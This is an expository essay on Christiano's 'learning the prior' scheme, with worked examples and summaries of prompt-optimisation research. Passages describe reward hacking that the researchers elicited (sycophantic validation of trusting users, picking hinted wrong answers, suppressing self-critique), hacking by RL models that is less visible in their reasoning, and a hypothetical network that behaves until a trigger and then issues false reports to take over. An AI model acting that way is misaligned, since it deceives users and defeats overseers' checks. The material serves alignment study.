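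A language model's prior can be useful without matching the human prior. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, use one to work out which program a person has in mind. Their system asks for the program's output on inputs chosen to separate the remaining candidates, and stops when one candidate has more than half the probability. If the language model gives the right program a prior of one in a million and every answer carries at least one bit of information, the system needs at most 19 questions. It returns a wrong program only if that program had a higher prior than the right one and agreed with every answer. The method improved accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model working alone, and Chan and Cotterell found that errors in the model's prior limited the method.

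In that system, a further question can expose a bad prior, because the user knows what the program should do. But when nobody can check the answers, a model that favours mathematical rules more than people do could choose differently from them without anyone noticing.

Newer models may also move away from the human prior as they improve, because developers increasingly train them by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. Piriyakulkij and colleagues, who wanted many plausible guesses rather than a single answer that earns the highest reward, avoided such models. People who write a lot on the internet are also unlikely to represent everyone, so training on text has the same weakness that Jacoby and colleagues found in online experiments.

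Ellis's approach is a compromise in which the language model supplies the hypotheses and the features of sentences, and people's judgments determine the weights. The approach worked for two concepts outside the original data, which is the kind of extension a machine would need. But those concepts were short rules about coloured shapes, much like the ones used for tuning. Researchers would need new human judgments to find out whether the fitted weights still hold for explanations that are longer or about unfamiliar subjects.

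## Choosing an explanation by human plausibility and fit to the data

In 2020 Christiano proposed a scheme called "learning the prior", in which a machine searches for an explanation that fits the data. As it searches, people judge how plausible each candidate is and what it predicts. Beth Barnes, who worked on the scheme with him at the AI company OpenAI, restated it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, where she calls it a research proposal rather than an algorithm. On the podcast AXRP (2021), she said that they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, though the direction looked right.

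### From a hired forecaster to a search

Suppose D contains forecasting questions x from the past few years, each with its answer y, and D* contains questions x about the coming years. Ordinary training would fit a network to D and then run it on D*, so how it generalizes from past to future would depend on the network's default prior, which Christiano considers unsafe.

If D and D* are both short, a person can read D, learn from it, and answer the questions in D* without a machine.

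If D* grows to a million questions while D stays short, the forecaster can answer a few thousand picked at random from D*, and a network can learn to imitate these answers and handle the rest. The forecaster makes the riskier generalisation, from the past to the future. The network generalises only from some questions in D* to others, so its training cases and later cases are i.i.d., meaning drawn independently from one distribution.

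The difficult case is the one where D is also too long to read. Here Christiano puts an explanation Z between the data and the forecaster. Z might be a few pages of background material, with some models for extrapolating trends, a few general assumptions, and estimates of many quantities. A person who has never seen D can do two things with these pages. They can judge how plausible the pages are, which gives Prior(Z). They can also take the pages on faith and judge how probable an answer is, which gives P(y | x, Z). The scheme looks for the explanation Z* that maximises

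log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), summed over the examples (x, y) in D

This is the MAP rule with human judgments in both terms. The forecaster considers only one example at a time, and the machine does the addition.

One reader of Barnes's post wondered whether the scheme amounts to asking a person to specify the task. Barnes replied that it is for cases where nobody could, because the lessons are spread over more data than a person can take in. Some of those lessons may have no support other than the data. In the AXRP interview, Barnes imagines someone who has found that thinking about energy solves certain physics problems more often than thinking about forces, and who can justify this only by pointing to past problems. Anyone who doubted it would have to go through those problems again. If the lesson is written into Z, one pass through the data is enough, and people can consult Z whenever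 the question comes up.

### The training steps

The sum has one term for every example in D, and the search may try a great many explanations, so people cannot make all the judgments themselves. In Barnes's version, networks learn to imitate them:

1. People judge how plausible some candidate explanations are, and a prior network learns to predict their judgments.
2. People look at single examples from D alongside a candidate Z and judge how probable the recorded answer would be if Z were true. A likelihood network learns to predict these judgments.
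3. A search uses the two networks to look for the Z with the highest total score.
4. As the search reaches new kinds of explanation, people judge some of those too, and both networks train on the new judgments.
5. When the search has settled on Z*, people use it to answer a random sample of the questions in D*.
6. An answering network learns to imitate these answers and then handles the rest of D*.

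The likelihood network learns what people would predict from Z and never trains on the true answers. A commenter on Christiano's proposal worried that knowledge about the world would be hidden in this network, where no one could read it. Christiano replied that storing such facts would not help the network, since it is trained only to match what a person would say. A fact about the data can improve the score only if it is in Z, where it changes people's predictions.

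Step 4 guards against a search that exploits the networks' mistakes. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in searching for prompts that make a language model give a particular answer. Methods that optimize only for eliciting the answer consistently find unintelligible strings. The researchers attribute this to the task, since more than one prompt can elicit the same answer. They instead sample from a posterior, which yields readable prompts that still work. In Christiano's scheme, the likelihood network might mistakenly give a meaningless string a high score for a while, but the string would lose that score once people tried to make predictions with it.

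Few people can put a probability on several pages of text. Christiano suggests asking for the ratio between two explanations' priors, and Barnes suggests asking only which of the two is more plausible. Either could guide the search, because adding the same constant to every log prior leaves the ranking unchanged. But they are not interchangeable. The usual way to turn choices into scores s assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

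1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If 95 people in 100 find explanation A more plausible than explanation B, A's score is 2.9 higher, which corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The same people might say a thousand to one if asked how much more plausible A is. If everyone chooses A, the choices put no upper limit on the difference. Comparisons therefore show which explanation is more plausible more reliably than they show by how much, and the size of the difference matters when we weigh the prior against the data.

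The search may be the hardest part, because long texts, unlike a network's parameters, have no obvious direction of improvement. Christiano proposes having people write candidate explanations, or small changes to the current one, and training a network to imitate how they explore. The likelihood network also needs to be accurate only near the current Z. Even so, few developers would choose this procedure unless it were almost as easy as training directly on D.

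They would also want answers as good as those from ordinary training. A forecaster with a few pages of notes may do worse than one who has spent years practising on D. Christiano would therefore make Z far longer than anyone can read and have AI systems help people use it.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the scheme with dog breeds. The labellers are familiar with dogs but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. Every husky in the labelled photographs D is standing on snow, while D* includes huskies on grass. Z is a set of written instructions for labelling a photograph. Two candidates differ only in their entry for huskies:

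- The dog rule: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.
- The snow rule: a photograph shows a husky if there are many white pixels in its lower half.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that D contains 500 photographs of huskies and that labellers following either rule give the correct label a probability of 97% for each one. No other breed appears on snow, so the two rules do equally well on the remaining photographs too. The labellers find the dog rule a thousand times as plausible, because they expect the name of a breed to depend on the animal and not on the ground under it. In natural logarithms, leaving out the other breeds:

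| Rule | Prior | Log prior | Fit to 500 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog rule | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −15.2 | −19.8 |
| Snow rule | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −15.2 | −26.7 |

Both rules fit D equally well, so the odds after seeing D are still a thousand to one. The search chooses the dog rule, the labellers use it to recognise huskies on grass in a sample from D*, and the answering network learns from their labels. A network trained directly on D might have learned to detect snow.

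In practice nobody would use this scheme for dogs. People already know how to identify the breeds, and even if they didn't, the labellers could study D and make their own notes. Barnes says the scheme becomes necessary when the connection between appearance and breed is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### How much data it takes to overturn the prior

The prior decided the matter because the two rules fit equally well. Now suppose the snow rule has a slight advantage. Some of the huskies are half hidden behind sledges, so labellers looking for a wolf-like dog still give the correct label 97%, but labellers looking for snow give it 99%. Each photograph then multiplies the odds for the snow rule by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. The number of photographs needed to cancel the prior is

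n = log(prior odds) / log(0.99/0.97) = 6.91 / 0.0204

which is about 338.5, so the 339th photograph tips the balance. With all 500, the snow rule leads by 27 to 1.

A stronger prior does not help much. If the labellers found the dog rule a million times as plausible, instead of a thousand times, the snow rule would need 677 photographs instead of 339. Reducing the snow rule's advantage in fit has a larger effect. At odds of a thousand to one, it would need about 6,700 photographs if the figures were 97.1% against 97%. But machine learning data sets can be far larger than that, and over a million photographs of huskies, the same odds can outweigh an advantage of at most about 0.0007% per photograph. The human prior therefore decides between explanations that fit D equally or almost equally well, and a large enough D can outweigh it.

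Learning should usually work this way, since people's first impressions are often wrong. Here it does harm because D contains no photographs on which the rules disagree. If D included one photograph of a husky on grass, and labellers gave its correct label a probability of 97% under the dog rule and 1% under the snow rule, that photograph would cancel the snow rule's advantage on about 224 others.

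The search could also find a better explanation than either. Suppose a third set of instructions describes huskies as wolf-like dogs and adds that those in D were all photographed on snow. Labellers could then use snow as a clue to the half-hidden dogs in D, and ignore it in D*. If they found these instructions a tenth as plausible as the plain dog rule, the instructions would still fit D as well as the snow rule does and beat it by 100 to 1. So the data can outweigh the prior when no plausible explanation fits as well as an implausible one. This can happen because people's concepts cannot capture the pattern, or because the search has missed a plausible explanation that captures it.

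Mistakes in the labels are a likely source of such advantages because, as Barnes told AXRP, they favour a model that predicts the labellers over an honest model of the world. If an honest explanation gives a wrong label a probability of 2% and a description of the labeller's habits gives it 90%, each such mistake multiplies the odds in favour of the second explanation by 45. Two mistakes are enough to overcome odds of a thousand to one against it.

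Barnes also describes an explanation that would fit almost perfectly, "copy whatever a certain large neural network outputs." People who accepted it would get every answer in D right but have no idea whether to trust the network on D*. The prior has to penalize this explanation, and by the arithmetic above, the penalty must be enormous if the network fits even slightly better than anything people can understand. A penalty that large could be reasonable, because a particular list of a billion parameters is one of an astronomical number of possible lists. But an account that puts everything the network has learned into words might be just as long and suffer a similar penalty. Barnes hopes that any explanation that reveals more of the network's structure would beat simply trusting the network, but admits that it is unclear how to arrange this.

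### One best explanation or many

*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later exposition of Christiano's idea, derives the objective from Bayes' rule, assuming that the answers in D are independent given Z. Z* is then the explanation that a person would find most probable if they could learn from all of D.

The photographs need to be independent. Ten photographs of the same husky taken within a second add ten terms to the sum, although the last nine contain hardly any new information. If the 339 photographs in the example showed only 34 dogs, the snow rule's lead would look about ten times as well supported as it was.

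It is less clear whether Z should be a single explanation. Christiano wrote that Z represents a full posterior, so it might contain, for instance, the statement that a disease's reproduction number (the average number of people each patient infects) is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. Barnes also told AXRP that Z was not meant as a point estimate. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that Christiano also describes Z* as the set of assumptions that works best on past data. It adds that concrete descriptions of the scheme always seem to amount to a MAP choice.

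We can write the other version down. Let Z spread its weight over several hypotheses h, with Z(h) the weight on each, and let p(h) be the weight each had under the human prior. Instead of log Prior(Z), the score uses minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Z has moved from the prior:

KL(Z, p) = Σ Z(h) log (Z(h) / p(h))

Moving away from the prior now carries a penalty, which a better fit has to offset. According to Barnes, this makes the result exactly what a correct Bayesian update on D would give. That is true if the fit to each example is calculated by taking the logarithm of the probability each hypothesis gives it, then averaging over the hypotheses. But Christiano also wants people's predictions to reflect the uncertainty in Z, so they would naturally average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm.

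The order matters. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both equally plausible, and 100 flips give 60 heads. Bayes' rule favours the first hypothesis by about 12 quintillion to 1 (9^20). If people average the probabilities first, the best Z puts only about 62% on the first hypothesis, because the mixture then predicts heads about 60% of the time. This weighting is not the posterior, but it gives a better forecast than either hypothesis alone, since the coin evidently matches neither.

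Recent experiments with language models show that a population of explanations, weighted by fit, can predict better than a single one. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) sets out to improve a system in which a language model makes predictions by following a written hypothesis, and another call to the model revises the hypothesis after seeing the errors. Different runs of that system on the same data can end with very different hypotheses. The new system keeps ten hypotheses at once, weights them by how well they fit the data, and combines their predictions by weighted vote. One task was to discover that lists of four whole numbers belong to class 1 when their digits add up to an even number. A single run of the old system averaged 87% accuracy, and an unweighted vote of five runs got 67%, because wrong rules outvoted the right one. The new system reached 100% every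 time. It took about 15 times as long as a single run of the old one, and all the tasks were small and artificial.

Zhang and colleagues cannot calculate the prior of a hypothesis, so they use a language model to generate the starting hypotheses and then choose by fit alone. In one version of the system, a revised hypothesis always replaces the old one if it fits at least as well. Otherwise, it replaces the old one with a probability equal to the ratio of the new fit to the old. This version would always accept a change from the dog rule to the snow rule in the husky example, because the two fit equally well. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives the prior a larger role. A language model reads a description of a problem and writes many statistical models for it, and the method averages their results, weighting each by its marginal likelihood. An idea counts for more if the language model produces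 it often, because it then appears in more of the models being averaged. Both methods still rely on a language model to select which explanations to consider, whereas Christiano's scheme asks people to score the explanations.

### Explanations that produce the predictions

A reader of Barnes's post proposed a simpler approach, in which we train a system to make predictions and explain them, reward it when the predictions come true, and penalise it when the explanation sounds fishy. Barnes replied that nothing in this approach would make the explanation match the reasoning behind the predictions.

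Suppose the system detects huskies by the snow but has learned to describe them as fluffy and wolf-like. It scores perfectly on D for both accuracy and plausibility, but fails when a husky is on grass. In imitative generalisation, the fit of an explanation Z depends on how well people predict when they use it. Z can therefore get credit for patterns in the snow only if it mentions them, and then people can judge whether they are plausible.

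Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, compared the two kinds of explanation in language models. They built three tasks with scoring flaws that a model could exploit. In one, simulated users described dubious ideas, and a model scored higher if it agreed with users who had followed AI advice uncritically in the past. Some models were trained by reinforcement learning, which changes a network's parameters to earn higher scores, and wrote out their reasoning before each answer. In the other condition, the parameters stayed fixed and a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions to raise the score, so anything learned had to be in the instructions.

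Across all three tasks, instructions that led to frequent exploitation of the scoring usually described the exploit. One set told the model to work out from the user's history whether they were trusting or sceptical, then to confirm trusting users' ideas and debunk sceptical users' ideas. Models that had learned to exploit the scoring through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning, even when they did it about as often. The researchers could also delete the instructions that described the exploit, which generally reduced the exploitation and improved performance on the real task.

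This readability limited performance, since in two of the three tasks no instructions scored as high as reinforcement learning. The instructions also left out some of the model's behaviour. In an early version of one task, the model already exploited the flaw without being told to, so the instructions did not need to mention it. The same would happen with human readers, whose predictions come partly from Z and partly from what they already believe. An assumption that everyone shares could therefore affect every answer in D* without appearing in Z.

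A commenter on the work saw strong similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no experiments on that scheme itself. The results support the claim that people can read what a system has learned if the system must act on written instructions. They do not test the role of the human prior, because a language model followed the instructions and the score did not include how plausible the instructions were to people.

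### The answering network's own prior

Several readers of Christiano's proposal suspected that it only moves the problem, because the answering network is an ordinary neural network whose prior determines how it extends the labellers' answers to the rest of D*. Christiano replied that neural networks do well when new cases come from the same source as the training cases, and that people can label as large a sample of D* as the network needs. Another reader pointed out that two networks with different designs would still give different answers to some questions after training on the same sample, and that these differences must come from the networks. Christiano accepts this. He claims that people determine the step from one kind of question, D, to another, D*.

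Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argues that a network still depends on its prior even when all its cases are sampled from a single source. As in the Number Game, the examples alone do not determine which distribution they came from. A network that does well on fresh cases must therefore have favoured the right distribution from the start, and if its prior is malign, it could do harm on these cases too. Rohin Shah answered that this is the well-known "no free lunch" theorem and makes little difference in practice, because a network with such an unsuitable prior would fail on test questions and nobody would use it.

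Shah's answer covers a network that is bad at the task, but not one that does well on tests and fails rarely. One reader imagined a network that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N questions, giving a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a catastrophic answer, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Testing can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If people check 3,000 random answers and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to about a thousand failures in a million answers.

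Christiano agrees that the scheme guarantees quality only on average and that rare failures need a separate remedy. He says it is still an improvement, because Z* at least lets people recognise a bad answer. Before, nobody knew which answers to the questions in D* were good, so a system might be wrong most of the time without anyone noticing. He also expects an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are small changes to a picture that make a network misread it.

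Shah noted that agents with aims of their own also remain possible, and *Notes on Learning the Prior* agrees, finding no strong arguments to the contrary. The prior and likelihood networks might contain such agents as well. A later commenter asked how anyone could use a possibly malign prior to learn one known to be safe, since an agent that could influence the first would have reason to corrupt the second. People's direct judgments of new explanations offer some protection, but only for the explanations they check.

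### Whether sampling or checking makes the scheme safer

Hubinger doubts that the questions a network gets in use are ever i.i.d. with those it trained on. At the very least, they come later, and a network may be able to detect that. Christiano had earlier used the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge that nobody had factored. A network that behaved well until its input contained the factors would pass every test, because its trainers could not produce them.

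Hubinger considers the scheme valuable because it has a property he calls verifiability, meaning that people can check any answer in D* by working it out themselves from Z*. Checking a random sample of answers shows how the network behaves on average, even if the questions have changed since training. Some other proposals for supervising AI systems lack this property, because the correct answer either takes an impossible amount of computation or depends on the system people are trying to check.

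Shah could not see how this differs from ordinary testing. Choosing at random which answers to check splits the questions into two i.i.d. groups, and the results from one group apply to the other for the usual statistical reasons. As with ordinary testing, random checks fail if the network can predict which answers people will check. They also cannot catch in advance a network that misbehaves only after somebody factors RSA-2048. Shah's example was a network that predicts daily COVID-19 cases from a simple formula in Z* until then, and afterwards reports a billion cases so that everyone stays indoors while it takes over.

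Hubinger answered that a network that expects random checks while it is in use has less freedom than one whose answers people trust without checking. This is true, but random checks help only if a single bad answer does limited damage before somebody checks it. In the COVID example, the first bad answer might do irreversible damage.

Shah and Hubinger came to agree that training on questions like those in D* mainly makes the answers good, and that safety depends on whether the answers people check resemble the ones they rely on. Hubinger added that people need not work out each answer independently. They could look at the network's answer together with a justification, and accept it if they became convinced that they would have reached the same answer from Z*. People could then check answers that are too laborious to produce, and in this respect verifiability goes beyond ordinary testing.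 Shah was surprised that Hubinger relied on the assumption that whatever convinces people is true. Hubinger shared the concern, but pointed out that debate, a procedure in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, depends on the same assumption.

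## What form the explanation can take

People can check an answer against Z* only if they can use Z*. In the examples so far Z was short, such as a few pages of forecasting notes or a list of dog breeds. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes sets three demands that Z would have to meet on harder tasks:

- It can hold whatever a neural network could learn from D.
- A machine can search for a good one.
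- People can understand it well enough to predict with it and to judge how plausible it is.

The first two demands come from competitiveness, the requirement that a safer method perform about as well as ordinary training with similar resources. Christiano compares his scheme with a network trained directly on D, which on many tasks is much stronger than an unaided person. Ordinary training solves one optimisation problem, whereas his scheme has to find Z and also train a network to predict what people would say given Z. Either part could be harder than fitting a single network to D.

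Christiano thinks competitiveness also matters for safety, because if Z left out useful lessons from D, training would again reward an agent inside the system that had learned them.

### A few pages

A few pages of text are easy to use, but they hold very little. Ten pages contain about 5,000 words, or 50,000 bits at a generous ten bits a word. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes up 16 billion bits. Much of that may be redundant, but even if 99.9% were, the remaining 16 million bits would be far more than ten pages can hold.

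The size of the network does not matter if the lessons of D have a compact core. One reader of Christiano's proposal gave the example of data on planetary motion, for which Z could be the laws of physics. Recognising dogs probably has no such core. Barnes points out that people learn a breed more easily from examples than from a description, and that labellers who look for features on a written list may do worse than those who rely on unconscious pattern matching. Diagrams would help with dogs, because people are very good at seeing. It is much less clear what would help someone follow instructions about how proteins fold.

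### A library that nobody reads through

Christiano's first extension was to let Z be a library of facts and rules of thumb. To hold 16 billion bits at ten bits a word, it would need 1.6 billion words, which would take about twelve years to read at 250 words a minute without stopping. So people would need help to use it. Assuming everything in the library were true, two AI systems could debate what to predict about a question, each citing short passages for the person to read. Alternatively, the reader could be an amplified human, a person helped by AI systems that break a large question into parts small enough to judge.

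An explanation the size of a library seems workable for making predictions. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares using one to answering questions with a few hours to check Wikipedia for each. A labeller looking at a photograph of a dog needs only the entries on dogs that look similar. But to judge how plausible the library is, someone has to assess all of it. Searching for an explanation of this size is also harder than searching for one of a few pages, because there is far more text to write and revise.

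A reader asked Christiano whether AI systems that can help people use an enormous library could also help them use D directly, without Z. Christiano answered that the amplified human would still have to decide what to conclude from D, at least as well as a neural network does. The reader thought Z was worth having if it is much smaller than D, because the work of extracting the lessons then happens once instead of for every question.

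The same reader worried about the helpers because they are neural networks too. If they learned to use the library on questions from D and then had to use it on questions from D*, the scheme would again depend on how a network generalises to a new kind of question. Christiano's answer was to train the helpers on both kinds of question, or to train separate helpers for each.

### A text that another model generates

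Christiano thought that complex beliefs might need even longer texts, perhaps trillions of words. Reading one trillion words would take about 7,600 years. Nobody could write out or store many versions of such a text during a search, so he proposed that a second model generate whatever part of it someone asks for.

In the simplest version, the model receives a number i and outputs the i-th word. Christiano expected this to fail if the text were one long string. It would be difficult because the model would have to produce the 600-billionth word without having written the ones before it. He preferred a tree, in which the model explains a complicated object at the top in terms of slightly simpler ones, and so on down to descriptions that a person can read. If each entry leads to ten simpler ones, a trillion entries lie twelve steps from the top, and at each step the model only has to explain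 one entry in terms of the ten below it.

To make the tree searchable, Christiano gave the generating model an extra input, a compact numerical code z. Changing the code changes the whole text. The machine would search over codes, which can be adjusted in small steps, and would never edit the text directly. The generating model would learn to imitate amplified humans' explanations, so that most codes stand for something a person might propose. The search ends with a code z*, and people see only the pieces of its text that they ask the model to unpack.

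In principle, this form of Z has enough room, and there is a possible method of search. But people need AI systems at every step to use it, and parts of the text that never came up in training might matter later. Christiano had a partial answer to the second problem. The system that estimates the prior has a reason to examine every part of Z, because unnecessary parts make Z more complicated and so less plausible. Parts that matter for D* should therefore have already come up in training.

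About a year after the original proposal, Christiano wrote that he had generally moved away from this approach. One reason was a difficulty found in research on debate, where a dishonest system can build an argument so large that its opponent cannot find the mistake. He also expected Z* to be roughly as big as the parameters of a network trained on D and to reflect that network's structure, because the parameters are already a condensed record of what the network learned from D, and Z has to compete only with that network. He admitted that this seemed very hard and might in some sense only restate the original problem, since people would still need a way to reason with what the network had learned.

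### A network with notes on its parts

Barnes describes a Z of this kind, consisting of a neural network and written notes on what its parts do. One note might read that neuron 327 indicates dog ears, and another that the final neuron indicates a husky. Labellers who accept the notes can run the network on a new photograph and see which parts respond. The notes distinguish this Z from the bare instruction to copy whatever a large network outputs.

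Such a Z contains a network, so it can hold what a network learns. Ordinary training on D also gives the search a good starting point, a network that already detects many features of dogs. The machine can then adjust the parameters and the notes together to raise the total score for plausibility and fit.

The notes can be much shorter than a full description in words, because people can use some parts of the network without knowing how they work. Barnes imagines a blind labeller who, given only text, would have to go through a photograph pixel by pixel, following instructions for calculating where the edges are. If the labeller had a network with parts labelled, for example, "floppy ears" and "tail", they would only have to combine a few results.

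The notes have to be true, though, and the data cannot guarantee that. Suppose the network has learned to detect snow and the notes call its snow detector a husky detector. Every husky in D stands on snow, so labellers who trust the notes give the right answers on D, and the false note fits as well as a true one. The prior is meant to rule out the false note. People look at how the parts connect, and they find it implausible if a snow detector sets off the husky detector with no contribution from ears, tail or coat.

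This works when the notes on the lower parts are accurate. If the notes also called the snow detector a "pale coat" detector, its connection to "husky" would look reasonable. To find the error, someone would have to trace the detector down to the pixels and notice that it responds to brightness in the lower half of the picture, wherever the dog is. In a large network, people would have to do this for many parts, so usability is the weak point of this form of Z. Barnes says it is unclear what notes would let people draw on everything a network knows, or understand it well enough to judge its plausibility.

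### Reading a network instead of running it

Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who devised debate, similarly wrote in 2022 that he thought a Z made of weights (a network's parameters) was "a likely endpoint". *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that Z may match an ordinary network's performance only if it contains what Irving calls a "homomorphic image" of that network's weights, a simplified copy that preserves how the parts relate to one another. For example, a simplified copy of a husky classifier might replace a thousand neurons with "pointed ears", provided that "pointed ears" affects the classification just as those neurons did.

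The proposal then starts to look like microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In microscope AI, people train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network to make decisions. This way, they don't use anything resembling an agent, and they can inspect a concept before relying on it. Barnes mentions an early example, OpenAI's collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to. The team that made it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

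Barnes sees microscope AI and imitative generalisation as converging. Microscope AI trains a network and then extracts something people can understand, while imitative generalisation searches directly among things people can understand. Both fail if no understandable version of the network's knowledge exists. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether, if Irving is right, imitative generalisation reduces to microscope AI.

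Even then, the two methods would differ in when people's judgment comes in. In microscope AI, the network's default prior determines what it learns, and people judge the result afterwards. If training has produced a snow detector, people with good tools will discover this and can refuse to use it, but the network may contain nothing better. In imitative generalisation, the plausibility score affects the parameters during the search and can push the network towards detecting ears and coats. This advantage depends on people being able to judge the network many times during training, which demands much more of them than studying it once at the end.

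In a reply to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said that some of a model's knowledge is statistical, and that he did not see how anyone could convey it to people without a simplifying assumption that loses some of it. Either the loss must be small enough to be safe, or the model must act only on the knowledge that people can interpret.

### Systems that learn by writing

Working systems that store what they learn in readable text have so far used short texts that machines read. In 2018 Jacob Andreas, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine published a method called learning with latent language. A network first learned from human descriptions to carry out a task, such as sorting images, when given a sentence describing it. To learn a new task from examples, the system generated candidate sentences and kept the one that led to the fewest errors. That sentence stored what an ordinary network would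 store in adjustable numbers. The classifiers that Zhang and colleagues improved by keeping ten hypotheses work the same way, but a general-purpose language model reads the text.

Prompt optimisation applies this idea to the instructions given to a language model. One widely used optimiser, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), keeps a pool of candidate prompts and improves them in a loop:

1. A language model called the executor attempts a small batch of tasks using a prompt from the pool.
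2. A second model, the optimiser, reads the tasks, the answers and their scores, and writes a new version of the prompt.
3. The executor repeats the same tasks with the new prompt. If the average score rises, the prompt joins the pool and gets a score on a separate set of validation tasks.
4. The next prompt to revise comes from those that hold the top score on at least one validation task, which keeps different strategies in play.

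At the end, the prompt with the highest average validation score wins.

### Strategies written in plain English

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes the experiments on tasks with exploitable scoring more fully. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and the optimisers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The first task was the set of conversations in which agreeing with trusting users earns a higher score. The second used multiple-choice exam questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a black square beside it. On those questions, only the hinted answer earned the reward. In the third, the model linked two words through a chain of common phrases and then had to list reasons each link might be invalid. The grader read this list, so honest self-criticism risked a lower score.

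For each task, the researchers also calculated a true reward, which measures what they actually wanted. The table shows the highest-scoring prompts, using the black square as the example for the exam questions. The exploit rate counts only cases where the exploit was possible.

| Task | Strategy in the prompt | Reward optimised | True reward | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | Choose any option marked with a black square, whatever the facts | 0.89 | 0.39 | 100% |
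| User beliefs | Validate the beliefs of users who trust AI and debunk those of sceptics | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | Call every link valid and never express doubt | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

The first row shows how the two rewards differ. The model gave the marked answer to every hinted question, and hinted questions made up half the test, so it must have answered about 78% of the others correctly to reach 0.89 overall. The true reward is 0.39, because the marked answers earn nothing and the rest earn half of 78%.

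Biddulph and Carroll had a language model look for descriptions of the exploit in the prompts and in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. On word chains, the checker caught 93% of exploiting answers from prompts with high exploit rates, but only 1% of those from reinforcement-learning models with a similar exploit rate. However, most of the prompt optimisers were explicitly encouraged to look for exploits. Only one run without that encouragement exploited the word-chain grader often, and the checker caught 32% of its exploiting answers.

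The gap also depends on which model does the checking. When a different model redid part of the work, the estimated figure for reinforcement learning on user beliefs rose from 45% to about 75% for the models that exploited most, though the prompts still did better. The researchers also deliberately chose exploits that need no written reasoning, which favours prompts. For complicated programming exploits, they expect a model's reasoning to be about as revealing as a prompt.

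### Deleting what people do not want

The researchers used a language model in place of a human editor to remove the exploits from the prompts. On word chains, this cut the average exploit rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true reward from 0.39 to 0.49.

That model had received a description of the exploit to look for. When it received only a general definition of exploiting flaws in the scoring, it did about as well on the other two tasks but very little on word chains, where the exploit rate fell only to 43%. It kept instructions such as leaving out the critique, which look harmless to a reader who does not know that every user had asked for a critique. People who judge an explanation need to know what the task is for, and they cannot always learn this from the explanation.

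Some traces remained after the deletions. One prompt still recommended words like "quantum" and "surveillance", which was enough to make the executor support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the executor as a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script, which made it copy the script's answer more often. A prompt can therefore change behaviour through its associations as well as its stated content.

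Long prompts also contain instructions that have no effect and distract the reader. The researchers had a model propose passages to remove, then tested the shortened prompts. In every task, they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter versions described the exploit as reliably as before. Cutting therefore makes an explanation easier to read with little loss of fit, though the original prompts were only a page or two long.

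### Whether prompts can match training

The evidence on performance is mixed. *GEPA* (2025), the paper that introduced the optimiser, reports that it scored higher than a standard form of reinforcement learning after far fewer attempts, and beat the leading rival prompt optimiser by over 10%. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, reinforcement learning scored higher than GEPA on two of the three tasks, but needed 20 to 160 times as many attempts.

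The gap narrowed when the optimiser was shown answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task. On word chains, this raised the average reward by 0.18. The method resembles microscope AI, except that the optimiser works from the trained network's behaviour, not its internals. Whatever the prompt fails to reproduce stays hidden in the network's parameters. One reader suggested comparing the internal activity of the trained model with that of the prompted one to find what the prompt had missed.

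A prompt can also fail because the executor does not follow it. In one version of the exam questions, the hint was the model's own earlier wrong answer, and the user asked the model not to anchor on it. Even with a clear instruction in the prompt to repeat that answer, the executor often obeyed the user. Removing the user's request raised the average reward of one prompt, which already contained the strategy, from 0.69 to 0.87. Christiano's scheme has the same weakness, because a good Z scores badly if people cannot bring themselves to reason from it.

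Some gains in prompt optimisation come from fitting the examples used for tuning. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tested 17 edited prompts on the examples that had guided the editing and on new ones. Accuracy rose by 7.9 percentage points on the tuning examples and 5.2 on the new ones. Of the 12 prompts that improved on the tuning examples, three did worse on the new ones than they had before editing. Copying was rarely the cause, since 16 of the 19 prompts checked shared no run of eight words with the test material.

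### Whether the knowledge is in the words

A prompt that contains real knowledge about a task should help any competent reader. A partial test of this is to try prompts on models they were not written for, and the results vary widely. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt written for one model improved all seven others on chess puzzles. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, but that prompt made five of the seven other models worse. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) found that prompts for correcting grammar often worked on other models. But one tuned for a Gemini model cut the score of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 50.7 to 23.6, because it made Qwen3-8B miss most of the errors.

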